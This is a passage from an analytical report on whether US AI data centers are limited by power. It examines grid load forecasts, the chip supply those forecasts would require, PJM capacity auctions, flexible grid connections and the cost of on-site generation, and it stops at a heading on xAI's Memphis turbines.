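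The forecast counted Batch Zero projects, so it depended on a list that was still changing. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reported an estimate by the data company Enverus that 21.7 GW of projects would get into Batch Zero. Six weeks later, ERCOT's list of eligible projects totaled about 205 GW. Enverus had examined only the 197 projects in its own database, which may explain part of the gap.

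Officials said that pausing connections for the governor's audit could also affect the next forecast, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. ERCOT stopped issuing official forecasts while it reworked its method. For a national reliability assessment, it temporarily used the previous year's adjusted figures for large customers and planned to replace them in September.

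### Five forecasts that measure different things

PJM and ERCOT forecast total peak demand in their regions, including demand from homes and factories. Other widely quoted forecasts cover larger areas or only data centers.

Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, adds up the forecasts that American utilities and grid operators file. In November 2025, it reported that these forecasts showed peak demand growing by 166 GW over five years, with about 90 GW of that for data centers. Based on market analysts' estimates, it thought the data-center figure was probably about 25 GW too high.

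Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts demand by estimating how many servers the United States has and how much electricity each uses, then adding cooling and other overhead. In a December 2024 report, it projected that American data centers would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. (A terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours.) *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the work with data from the market researchers Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also models equipment, but for the whole world. In its main scenario, published in April 2025, data centers use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024.

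| Forecast | Date | Region | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | January 2026 | 13 states and Washington, D.C. | Peak of 222 GW in 2036, all customers | Statistical model plus discounted utility reports |
| ERCOT | April 2026 | Most of Texas | Peak of 368 GW in 2032, all customers | Economic model plus utility reports |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | United States | Peak growth of 166 GW in five years, all customers | Sum of utilities' and grid operators' forecasts |
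| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | United States | 325–580 terawatt-hours in 2028, data centers only (average of 37–66 GW) | Number of servers and electricity per server |
| IEA | April 2025 | World | 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, data centers only (average of 108 GW) | Equipment model, main scenario |

ERCOT expected large customers in Texas alone to need more than 250 GW by 2032. That is over twice the average power the IEA expected all the world's data centers to use in 2030, based on its forecast of their energy use. Different dates and definitions cannot explain a gap that large.

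Forecasting demand by counting equipment avoids counting the same project in several places, but it can miss a boom in orders. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) charts projections from 11 organizations, and the newer ones tend to be higher. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has since raised its 2024 estimate for 2030 by 55 to 65 percent.

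### Why utilities' forecasts tend to be too high

The fullest case that forecasts are inflated is *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), by the consulting firm London Economics International. The environmental group that paid for the study, the Southern Environmental Law Center, has an interest in lower forecasts because utilities use high ones to justify new gas plants and pipelines.

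Duplicate requests inflate forecasts as well as queues. Public-interest groups told the federal energy regulator that PJM cannot check whether a project in one utility's area also appears in another's, so its forecast can count the same project twice. A PJM manager acknowledged that companies were pitching the same data centers in different places. A signed contract reduces the problem, but London Economics found that customers usually sign only after the utility has told them the cost and date of their connection. Utilities therefore give unsigned projects less weight in their forecasts, but they have little past experience to base the weights on.

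Contracts also vary in how strongly they discourage exaggeration. In the areas that London Economics examined, the minimum share of reserved capacity that customers had to pay for ranged from 50 to 85 percent. With a 50 percent minimum, a customer that expects to use 100 MW can reserve 200 MW without paying for demand it doesn't use. Some utilities also penalize customers for exceeding their reservations, which gives customers a reason to reserve extra.

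A data center's capacity is much larger than its usual draw. The IEA put the installed capacity of American data centers at 42 GW in 2024, a theoretical maximum that assumes every building is full of equipment. They used about 180 terawatt-hours that year, an average of around 20 GW. A planner who treated capacity as demand would have overstated average demand by about a factor of two. The error in peak demand would be smaller, since data centers draw more than average on hot afternoons.

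A utility that earns a regulated return on its investments also has little reason to question a high forecast. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a plant and lines, raises half of that from shareholders, and the regulator allows a 10 percent return on their money. Shareholders then earn about $50 million a year at first. If the data center never opens, other customers may have to pay for the equipment. The regulator can refuse to let the utility recover spending judged imprudent, which weakens the incentive to accept high forecasts. The incentive is also weaker where independent companies own the power plants and bear some of the risk.

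Customers do not always want high forecasts. Microsoft told Georgia's regulator in 2024 that overestimating data-center demand could lead the state to procure too much carbon-intensive generation. It recommended basing near-term decisions on mature projects with firm commitments.

London Economics also lists shortages of gas turbines and grid equipment among the reasons demand will fall short of forecasts. Unlike the other reasons, these shortages would support the claim that power is the limit on AI, because a data center that opens late for lack of a power plant is real demand that the grid could not meet.

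### The forecast of 1999

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the Forbes article "Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming" that half of the American electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills had estimated that the internet already used about 8 percent of the country's electricity and that computers of all kinds used about 13 percent.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the calculation and found that it overstated the internet's electricity use by about a factor of eight, partly because it assumed that equipment drew far more power than it did. The lab later found that office and network equipment used about 2 percent of American electricity around 2000. By 2023, data centers alone used 4.4 percent.

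The comparison with 1999 is useful mainly as a warning against multiplying a fast-growing number of devices by an unmeasured power draw per device, which Huber and Mills overestimated. Today's forecasters have meter readings from existing data centers, named customers and some signed contracts, none of which Huber and Mills used. Forecasts built from individual projects can still be badly wrong, mainly because they may count sites that will never open.

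### Why a shortfall could still be likelier than overbuilding

One reason to expect a shortfall is that forecasters have sharply raised their projections of demand. PJM's 2021 forecast had summer peak demand growing by 0.3 percent a year for the next decade, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. The 2026 forecast has it growing by 3.6 percent a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 3 percent and 42 percent. If demand grows even half as much as the newer forecast predicts, a utility that planned with the older one would have built far too little.

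A low forecast also takes longer to correct than a high one, because power plants take longer to build than data centers. If a utility learns in 2028 that demand in 2030 will be 10 GW higher than expected, it cannot build enough plants in time. If demand will be 10 GW lower, the utility can at least postpone the plants it hasn't started, and later growth in demand may use the ones it has already started or built. Until then, other customers might pay for the idle plants.

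Short-term results in PJM support this view. According to PJM's figures, data centers in four zones with published measurements drew 8.2 GW at the July 2025 peak, about 8 percent more than the 7.6 GW in that year's forecast. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) notes that the forecast may include some other large customers, so PJM may have underestimated data centers by slightly more.

| PJM zone, July 2025 | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
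|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |

Dominion's zone in Virginia accounts for almost all of the underestimate. It also has some of the country's longest waits for a connection, yet data-center demand grew faster there than PJM had expected. The waits may still have held demand down, since nobody knows how much the zone would have used without them.

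This tests a forecast published only about six months before the peak, when most of the data centers in it were already running, so it gives little reason to trust the figure for 2030. Texas had the opposite result in 2026, when demand set records but the filed forecast was still too high. PJM screens utilities' reports more strictly than ERCOT did for its April forecast, which probably explains much of the difference.

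Actual load is also an imperfect test of a forecast, because a data center without a connection draws nothing. Suppose a utility forecasts 10 GW of new demand and 6 GW appears. The other 4 GW could be duplicate requests, cancelled projects, or finished buildings waiting for substations, and the metered load would be the same in each case. To tell them apart, the utility would have to check which of the missing projects had buildings ready and chips on order.

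### How many chips the forecasts would need

In July 2025, London Economics checked data-center forecasts by calculating how many AI chips would have to exist for them to come true. It used forecasts from areas with about 77 percent of American generating capacity, taking the low end where a forecaster gave a range. Together, the forecasts implied 57 GW of growth in demand between 2025 and 2030.

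London Economics then estimated that each chip, including its share of cooling, storage and networking, would need just over 1,500 watts in 2025 and just over 1,750 watts in 2030. Starting with a 700-watt chip in 2023 reproduces these figures. The firm assumed that computing uses 59 percent of the electricity for equipment, so 700 watts of computing means about 1,190 watts for all equipment. Adding 20 percent for cooling and other losses gives about 1,420 watts, and growth of 3 percent a year raises that to around 1,510 watts in 2025.

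At that rate, the forecasts required an average of 5.8 million new chips a year. The world's main suppliers shipped 3.85 million in 2023, and London Economics assumed that their output would grow by an average of 10.7 percent a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. Over the six years, that would be enough chips for 63 GW, and the United States would need about 90 percent of them to meet the forecasts. The firm concluded that the forecasts were unrealistic.

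London Economics's estimate of chip supply is the weak part of its calculation. The firm took growth rates for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for cars and phones, and applied them to AI chips. On those assumptions, the world would make about 5.6 million AI chips in 2026. That October, Amazon alone was installing them at a rate of about 2.25 million a year, according to its chief executive. Some of these are probably smaller than the chips London Economics had in mind, but it is hard to believe that one company was taking 40 percent of world output.

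The result depends heavily on this growth rate. If output grew by 30 percent a year from the firm's 2025 level, meeting the same American forecasts would require about 53 percent of new supply instead of 90 percent. A 53 percent share is plausible for a country that already had about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing.

The next table applies the same check to other forecasts. It uses a round 2,000 watts per chip, with 1,000 for the processor (the rating of an Nvidia B200) and 1,000 for everything else, so 1 GW supplies 500,000 chips. The slow case uses London Economics' growth rates, and the fast case uses 30 percent a year. Both start from London Economics' estimate of about 5.1 million chips in 2025. For ERCOT, the table assumes that data centers make up 90 percent of the 250 GW from large customers, the same share as in ERCOT's queue.

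| Forecast of data-center growth | Gigawatts | Chips needed | Share of world output, slow growth | Share of world output, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 2025–2030 (upper estimate) | 30 | 15 million | 39% | 23% |
| Areas studied by London Economics, 2025–2030 | 57 | 28.5 million | 74% | 44% |
| Grid Strategies' national total, five years to 2030 | 90 | 45 million | 116% | 69% |
| ERCOT, to 2032 | 225 | 112.5 million | 200% | 93% |

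The table counts all data-center growth as AI, which makes the forecasts look harder to meet than they are. It also assumes that every chip runs at full power, which has the opposite effect. If chips drew 70 percent of their rated power on average, the forecasts would require over 40 percent more of them. Replacing worn-out or outdated chips would also use part of the world's chip output without adding electricity demand.

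Even if chip output grows fast, the Texas forecast would require almost all the AI chips made in the world from 2025 to 2032. Chip output could easily support PJM's figure. It could support the national total only if it keeps growing by about 30 percent a year and the United States keeps most of the chips, so Grid Strategies was probably right to consider that total somewhat high.

Utilities count the megawatts that customers request without checking whether those customers can get chips, so none of these forecasts is evidence that chips are plentiful. A forecast that demand will exceed supply by 30 GW in 2030 can be right only if about 15 million chips are available to use that power. If fewer are available, the power shortage will be smaller or will not happen.

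## Whether the United States is short of generation or of connections

Load forecasts estimate how much electricity data centers may need. Whether the United States has enough power plants to meet that need depends on a small number of hours each year.

### Energy over a year and capacity at the peak

A grid's load factor is its average demand divided by its highest demand. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found an average load factor of 53 percent across 22 areas that together account for 95 percent of American peak demand. A grid with that load factor and a peak of 100 GW uses 53 GW in an average hour. It also keeps some plants in reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so about half of its capacity is usually idle.

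Suppose a 5 GW data center that runs day and night joins this grid. In most hours, the existing plants can serve it by running more. At the peak, demand rises to 105 GW, and the grid operator has to add plants, use up some of its reserve or cut off some customers. AI's small share of yearly electricity use therefore doesn't show that the country has enough plants. But a customer who can switch off at the peak may not require new plants.

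### How much demand the grid could serve with occasional cuts

The Duke study estimated how much new demand existing grids could serve if the new customers used less power in the tightest hours. For each area, the researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter peaks as the most the grid could serve. They then added the same amount of new demand to every hour and measured how far the total went over that limit. They adjusted the amount until the cuts needed to stay within the limit equaled a chosen share of the energy the new customers could have used in a year.

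| Share of yearly energy lost | New demand served | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. A loss of 0.25 percent equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but in the study it is spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the customer's draw. In 88 percent of the hours with cuts, the new customers keep at least half of their power.

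The smallest of these results, 76 GW, is about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. If the 76 GW figure is roughly right, the United States had enough power plants to supply several years of AI growth, except during a few dozen hours a year.

### What the Duke study leaves out

The calculation assumes that a data center could connect anywhere in an area. Norris and colleagues warn that a new customer could stay within the area's total peak and still overload local lines. The study is therefore evidence about generating capacity and doesn't show that 76 GW of data centers could connect. In Santa Clara, where the city utility's own network was full, spare generating capacity elsewhere in California would not have powered the two empty buildings.

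The study's limit on what each grid can serve could be too low or too high. Operators keep reserves above the highest past peak, which the study does not count, so there may be more spare capacity than it estimates. But if a grid met its record peak in 2019, some of the plants that supplied it may since have closed. Factories and electric cars will also use some of the spare capacity.

The results are averages over nine years, so a customer could face far more cuts in a harsh winter. They also depend on demand alone, so they leave out shortages that can happen when demand is well below its record, for example when a gas plant freezes or on a windless evening. The study also does not check how quickly power plants can start up or change their output.

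Spare capacity also varies by region, which national totals don't show. In PJM, the study found room for 18 GW of new load if that load accepted a 0.5 percent cut in its electricity use, and 24 GW with a 1 percent cut. Upper estimates of data-center growth there reach 30 GW by 2030, so PJM could need new plants even if every new data center accepted such cuts.

The estimate depends entirely on customers accepting less than full power in some hours. The study caps total demand at the highest past peak, so it leaves no room for a customer who insists on full power in every hour. Only the reserves, which the study leaves out, could serve that customer.

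### How PJM's capacity auction works

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when the grid needs them most. It forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June, then adds a reserve large enough that it expects to run short on only one day in ten years. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do companies that promise to cut their customers' demand when PJM asks. PJM credits each plant only with the output it can count on in hours when the risk of a shortage is high.

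The capacity auction accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant in a zone the same price, which is higher when reserves are low. If the lines into a zone are too small to import the capacity it needs, plants in that zone receive a higher price. The auction can therefore help distinguish a shortage of plants, which raises prices everywhere, from a shortage of lines, which raises them in particular zones.

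Prices are in dollars per megawatt of credited capacity per day. At $325, a 1,000 MW plant credited with 790 MW earns about $94 million a year. At the price from the last auction before 2024, it would have earned about $8 million.

After prices jumped in the 2024 auction, the federal regulator, FERC, approved a temporary price cap and floor. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results since then.

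| Auction | Year covered | Price per MW-day | Reserve bought | Reserve target | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before 2024 | 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | None |
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | None |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% | None |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% | 6,517 MW |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% | 6,831 MW |

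The December 2025 auction was the first to miss the target since PJM created the market in 2007. PJM still bought enough capacity to cover the forecast peak with almost 15 percent to spare, but its risk of running short will be higher than one day in ten years.

### Why higher prices did not bring more plants

In July 2026, PJM bought 99 percent of the capacity that owners offered and still missed its target. When it simulated the same auction without the price limits, the price for most of the region rose to $554.72, but PJM would have bought only 77 MW more. This is strong evidence of a shortage of plants, since almost nothing was left to buy. The simulation used the offers owners had made, so it cannot show what a higher price might have attracted. But the auction was only about 23 months before the capacity was due, too late for most developers to plan and build a new plant.

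New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW to PJM's July 2026 auction, down from nearly 2,700 MW in July 2025, when PJM's forecast peak rose by more than 5,400 MW. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, says that investors are wary because they don't know how fast data-center demand will grow or how PJM will change its market. A developer who expects to run a plant for 30 years gets little reassurance from one year's price. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the energy consultancy Aurora said the system neither brought new capacity online nor encouraged customers to cut demand.

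New power plants also have to wait in a queue to connect to the grid. A plant that is ready to build but cannot get a connection leaves PJM short of generation, even though the immediate problem is the connection. The auction cannot distinguish a shortage caused by delayed connections from one caused by too few plants ready to build.

### How much of the shortfall comes from data centers

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to data centers, or 38 percent, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46 percent. These figures estimate how much lower the charges would have been without existing and expected data centers, not the data centers' share of demand. When supply is tight, removing any large group of customers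 would cut the price a lot, so by the same measure other groups could also account for a large part of the cost.

Some of the 2024 price increase may have had little to do with demand. PJM changed how it credits capacity for the 2025/26 year. Companies that cut demand on request had offered 9,321 MW in the previous auction and received credit for 10,146 MW. In 2024, they offered 8,010 MW and received credit for 6,085 MW. PJM also restated its target under the new method, so the lower credits do not translate directly into a shortage. Still, because the two auctions used different accounting, the tenfold price increase between them is a poor measure of demand growth.

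The price cap hides part of the shortage in the later auctions. Without it, the July 2026 charges would have been $29.7 billion, according to PJM's simulation. The cap also hides differences between zones. Every zone paid $325, but in the simulation the zone around Chicago would have paid $776.69, about 40 percent more than the rest. PJM also reported that late transmission upgrades had significantly affected the import limits for several zones, including Dominion's in Virginia. Most of the shortage was still region-wide, because simulated prices rose far above the cap even where lines were adequate.

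The shortfall also depends on the demand forecast. PJM planned to buy the missing 6,800 MW in a special purchase, with contracts of up to 15 years. In November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need only 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If Jefferies is right, more than 90 percent of the shortfall came from customers whom the utilities no longer expect by 2028/29.

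A lower forecast of electricity demand can reflect delays rather than weaker demand. Jefferies interpreted PJM's cut to an earlier forecast that way, Utility Dive reported. If a data center opens late because it is waiting for a substation, fewer power plants appear to be needed. Faster connections would then make the shortage of plants larger. If the data center is late because it lacks chips, more chips would have the same effect.

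The dispute over the forecast continued in late 2026. PJM's market monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. PJM planned to recalculate the shortfall before making its special purchase in March 2027, and to charge the large customers responsible, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

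The auctions are also limited evidence about idle chips, because the first year with a shortfall begins in June 2027. When Nadella complained in October 2025 that he lacked warm shells, PJM had more reserve than its target for that year. A regional shortage of generating capacity therefore doesn't explain why a building in PJM lacked power in 2025, though the expected shortage may have made utilities more cautious about new connections.

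### What the reliability assessments found

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, identified no high-risk regions in its assessment for the summer of 2026, according to Larson (2026) in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*. Analysts quoted there called this a reprieve because they expected data-center demand to tighten supplies again by 2030.

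In its newest assessment, published on November 18, 2026, NERC expects winter demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions, partly because of data centers, but its chief executive, Jim Robb, said the outlook for supply had improved (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The main dangers were in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, where limits on transmission lines and gas pipelines could cause shortages in extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). More gas plants would not help much when pipelines cannot deliver enough fuel to the existing ones.

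FERC's own winter assessment was less reassuring. It found more generation than a year earlier but a smaller margin for error, because data-center demand had surged, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026). The two assessments could both be right if supply grew but demand grew faster.

Neither seasonal assessment suggests that the country was already short of power plants in ordinary conditions. But a seasonal assessment covers only customers who will be connected that season. If a utility tells a 500 MW data center to wait until 2030, the region's risk of a shortage in 2026 looks lower than it would with the data center running. A low-risk assessment is therefore good evidence that the grid can supply the customers it covers, but weak evidence that it could supply everyone who wants to connect.

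According to headlines in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*, NERC's long-term forecast has peak demand rising by 24 percent because of new data centers. That forecast has the same weaknesses as the load forecasts it relies on. The collection also reports that the outlook for MISO, which operates much of the midwestern grid, improved because planned plants outpaced demand growth. A national shortage of plants is therefore harder to establish than a shortage in PJM.

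### Texas and PJM compared

Texas and PJM have similar room for flexible customers in proportion to their size. At a 0.5 percent loss, the Duke study found room for 10 GW in Texas, about 12 percent of the state's record demand, and 18 GW in PJM, about 11 percent of the peak PJM expected for 2026. The daily and seasonal pattern of demand therefore doesn't explain why the two regions' problems differ.

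In PJM, the best evidence points to a shortage of power plants. The grid operator accepted nearly all the capacity offered for 2028/29 and still fell short across the region. In Texas, the more visible obstacle is getting permission to connect. Most of the capacity in ERCOT's large-load queue had no studies in April 2026, and the governor's audit later delayed even developers who had met the requirements.

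Texas could still be short of power plants. ERCOT has no capacity auction like PJM's to reveal a shortfall years in advance, and the state's existing plants could not serve all the customers in the queue. But that would be a problem at the end of the decade, and only if developers build a large part of what they requested. For a data center trying to open in 2026, the studies, approvals and local lines were the earlier constraints.

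PJM is short of both generation and connections. Dominion's customers in Virginia face long waits for local connections, while PJM as a whole runs short of reserves. More plants in Ohio would reduce the regional shortfall but would not speed up a substation in Virginia. If that substation were built, a data center could start sooner, and its demand would increase the need for plants at the peak.

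### How a flexible connection could save time

A flexible connection gives a customer power sooner if the customer agrees to use less when the grid is most strained. It can help with shortages of both lines and power plants. If a data center promises to cut back when demand peaks, the utility may be able to postpone a new transformer or line. Some customers would have to cut back only when a line or power plant failed, and only until the utility finished the upgrade.

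PJM calculates how much capacity it needs by multiplying the forecast peak by 0.9401, a factor that accounts for reserves and for how it credits plants. Removing about 7,270 MW from the peak would therefore reduce the requirement by 6,831 MW and eliminate the shortfall. That reduction in the peak is slightly less than the 8,200 MW that data centers in four PJM zones drew at the July 2025 peak, and about a quarter of the highest estimates for growth by 2030, so PJM would not need every new data center to be flexible.

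For AI companies, the cost of power cuts looks small compared with the cost of waiting. The 100 MW site in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model initially earns about $2.4 billion a year. Losing 0.25 percent of that revenue would cost about $6 million a year, and losing 1 percent about $24 million, compared with $543 million for a one-year delay. These figures assume that lost revenue is proportional to lost power. A cut could cost more if it interrupted a long training run or broke a promise to customers, and less if the company could move the work elsewhere or use batteries.

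Some computing companies already cut their electricity use on request. Google has postponed non-urgent work during periods of grid stress in several American regions, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. In one month, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms earned more from taking part in ERCOT's programs than from mining, at times cutting its demand by 95 percent. An AI company has less reason to copy Riot, because it earns about $2,700 per megawatt-hour in the example above and would rarely be paid that much to switch off. Its reward for accepting cuts would have to be an earlier connection to the grid.

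### Few customers have accepted cuts at scale

ERCOT introduced an interim process in 2022 that offered flexible customers a chance to connect more of their demand within two years. By 2023, customers with more than 750 MW of what Norris and colleagues call "data mining load" had registered to adjust their demand on ERCOT's instructions. That is less than a tenth of the 10 GW the researchers found room for in Texas, and it doesn't show that AI data centers would accept the same terms. In California, the utility PG&E has a smaller pilot that offers faster connections to customers who cut back when local equipment is overloaded.

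Many developers still prefer firm service, which gives them power in every hour except in an emergency. In May 2026, PJM (2026) summarized replies to a request for information about its special purchase. Developers submitted 47 large-load projects averaging about 850 MW, or roughly 40 GW in total, and most wanted firm service. PJM was asking about new supply, so the replies probably came disproportionately from companies that wanted firm power. The replies still suggest that fewer developers may volunteer for power cuts than the Duke study would need.

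This preference for uninterrupted power counts against the claim that power is the binding constraint, because a company with idle chips should be eager to run them for 99 percent of the year. But many developers have not been offered a connection on those terms, and a landlord who has promised a tenant uninterrupted power cannot easily accept one. Developers may also doubt that the utility would keep the power cuts as short as a study predicts.

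Regulators have been an obstacle too. PJM proposed interim service for large customers who did not bring matching new generation, and their power would be cut when supplies ran short. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, grid operators filed new proposals with FERC, some focused on flexible demand. PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

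## What companies pay to get power sooner

Companies that did not want to wait for the grid could build their own generators. Those that did usually paid more per megawatt-hour than grid customers. That premium is better evidence of need than a remark on an earnings call, because a company that overstates its need for power when buying it loses money. The value of getting power a month earlier is separate from the cost of buying it. If the value is far higher than the cost, and sellers can deliver, a power shortage should not last long.

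### Epoch's argument, and its earlier forecast

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. The piece appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts don't necessarily reflect Epoch's views. CSIS had taken roughly the opposite position that year.

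In July 2026, Ostrovsky restated the argument that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, even from an expensive source such as on-site gas turbines. He added that American power generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that real electricity prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s. That is a fair answer to the claim that the country has lost the ability to build power plants, but flat prices during flat demand don't show how fast suppliers can respond to a sudden rise in demand.

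Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the annual cost of a typical hyperscaler site in a cost model by Epoch AI. The site has 1 GW of computing equipment and costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of servers and buildings spread over their working lives. About $590 million of that goes to electricity, assuming that the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, cooling and losses add 14 percent to electricity use, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would make the computing about 7 percent more expensive. The model assumes grid power, and generators on the site would probably raise the cost of the facility as well.

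Epoch had been more worried about power in 2024. Its August report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated how large a single training run (the computation that produces a model) could be by 2030, and concluded that power would probably limit the largest run before chips, data or communication delays did. It also noted that a company could get much more power if it paid for new power stations and planned three to five years ahead.

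The two publications addressed different questions, which explains part of the change. The largest training run needs an enormous amount of power at one site, or at a few sites that can work together, while the industry as a whole can build wherever power is available. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI also described how a company could split a 10 GW run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, which makes the limit at any one site matter less. By then, xAI had shown in Memphis that a company in a hurry could supply its own power.

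According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Waiting for power evidently did not stop this growth, but the trend doesn't show how much faster companies would have built without the wait.

### What a month of waiting costs

A 1 GW site that draws 80 percent of its capacity on average uses about 584,000 megawatt-hours a month. Paying an extra $50 per megawatt-hour to start sooner would cost its owner about $29 million a month. That $50 would raise the power price in Epoch's cost model by about 60 percent, a large premium for most businesses.

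Chips that the owner already has lose value whether or not they run. If the chips and servers for a 1 GW site cost $30 billion and the owner writes them off evenly over five years, the loss is $500 million a month. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at Stargate's Abilene site, which is about this size, at $32 billion. That includes buildings, so the round figure of $30 billion is probably a little high. At $20 billion, the loss would still be $333 million a month.

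The table shows how many months the chips would otherwise have to sit idle to justify paying the premium throughout the chips' five-year life.

| Extra price per MWh | Extra cost per month | Extra cost over five years | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $29 million | $1.75 billion | 3.5 months |
| $100 | $58 million | $3.5 billion | 7 months |
| $200 | $117 million | $7.0 billion | 14 months |

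A company that used its generators only until it was connected to the grid would pay the premium for a much shorter time, so it could afford a much higher premium.

The $500 million applies only to chips that the company has bought and can't use. A company that delays its order until the site is ready avoids that loss and gives up only the profit it would have made, though that profit can still be large. Scaled up to 1 GW, the delay cost in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model comes to about $450 million a month. Their calculation starts from revenue instead of depreciation, so the similar result is reassuring, but their calculation also assumes that the company can get chips on time.

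### A comparison of four ways to power a site

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, examines the same trade-off. It compares four ways to power an AI training site at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs for off-grid solar farms with batteries. One of the solar designs uses direct current throughout. Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so this design needs no inverters to convert the power to alternating current. Each off-grid design had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99 percent of hours.

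For each option, Newkirk and colleagues first calculated the cost of a kilowatt-hour over the life of the equipment. They then added the value of the computing lost while the site waited for power. They valued it at $2.40 per chip per hour, the market rent for an Nvidia H100, an older AI chip. Their main example was a site with 100,000 of these chips, which needs a power system of about 131 MW. At that rate, a year without power costs the site $2.1 billion.

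| | Solar and batteries, direct current | Gas plant | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed wait | 2 years | About 4 years | 2.5 to 5 years |
| Share of locations where it costs least | 85% | Almost none | 15% |
| Share if the gas plant takes 3 years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

Solar power was the better option in the study despite its higher price. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, the direct-current design delivered electricity for 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the study's grid price of 5.5 cents for Houston. At the site's average draw of roughly 100 MW, solar power would cost about $190 million a year more. Eleven years of that extra cost would equal the value of the computing lost in one extra year of waiting for power.

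The result depends heavily on how much an hour of computing on one chip is worth. At the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if that hour is worth more than $1.61. Newkirk and colleagues regard $2.40 as a likely minimum, because a company that valued the hour at less could rent out its chips instead.

That reasoning works for chips that already exist and could run elsewhere. But a company that waits five years for the grid buys its chips near the end of the wait, when it can get newer ones, so it loses the rent minus the cost of owning the chips. If that cost took up half the rent, the loss would be $1.20 an hour, and the grid would beat solar at most locations. The 85 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that chips are available and waiting, which is a large part of what anyone making the power claim has to prove.

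The grid waits are also doubtful, because Newkirk and colleagues took them from the generator queue, which covers power plants and not data centers. They acknowledge this and say that no better data exist. They also assumed that developers could get hundreds or thousands of acres for solar panels without delay, which is optimistic given how often residents have stopped data centers. Some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on the market. On the other hand, they left out the cost of any new substations and lines that a grid connection would require, which favors the grid.

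Few companies have built large off-grid solar farms for AI. Most of those in a hurry chose gas, and they got power much faster than the study's four years by renting turbines or buying smaller machines. For gas, the study models only new turbine plants, not engines or fuel cells. Its main comparison also keeps each site on one power source permanently, whereas a developer may run on gas for two years and then switch to the grid.

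### xAI's turbines in Memphis

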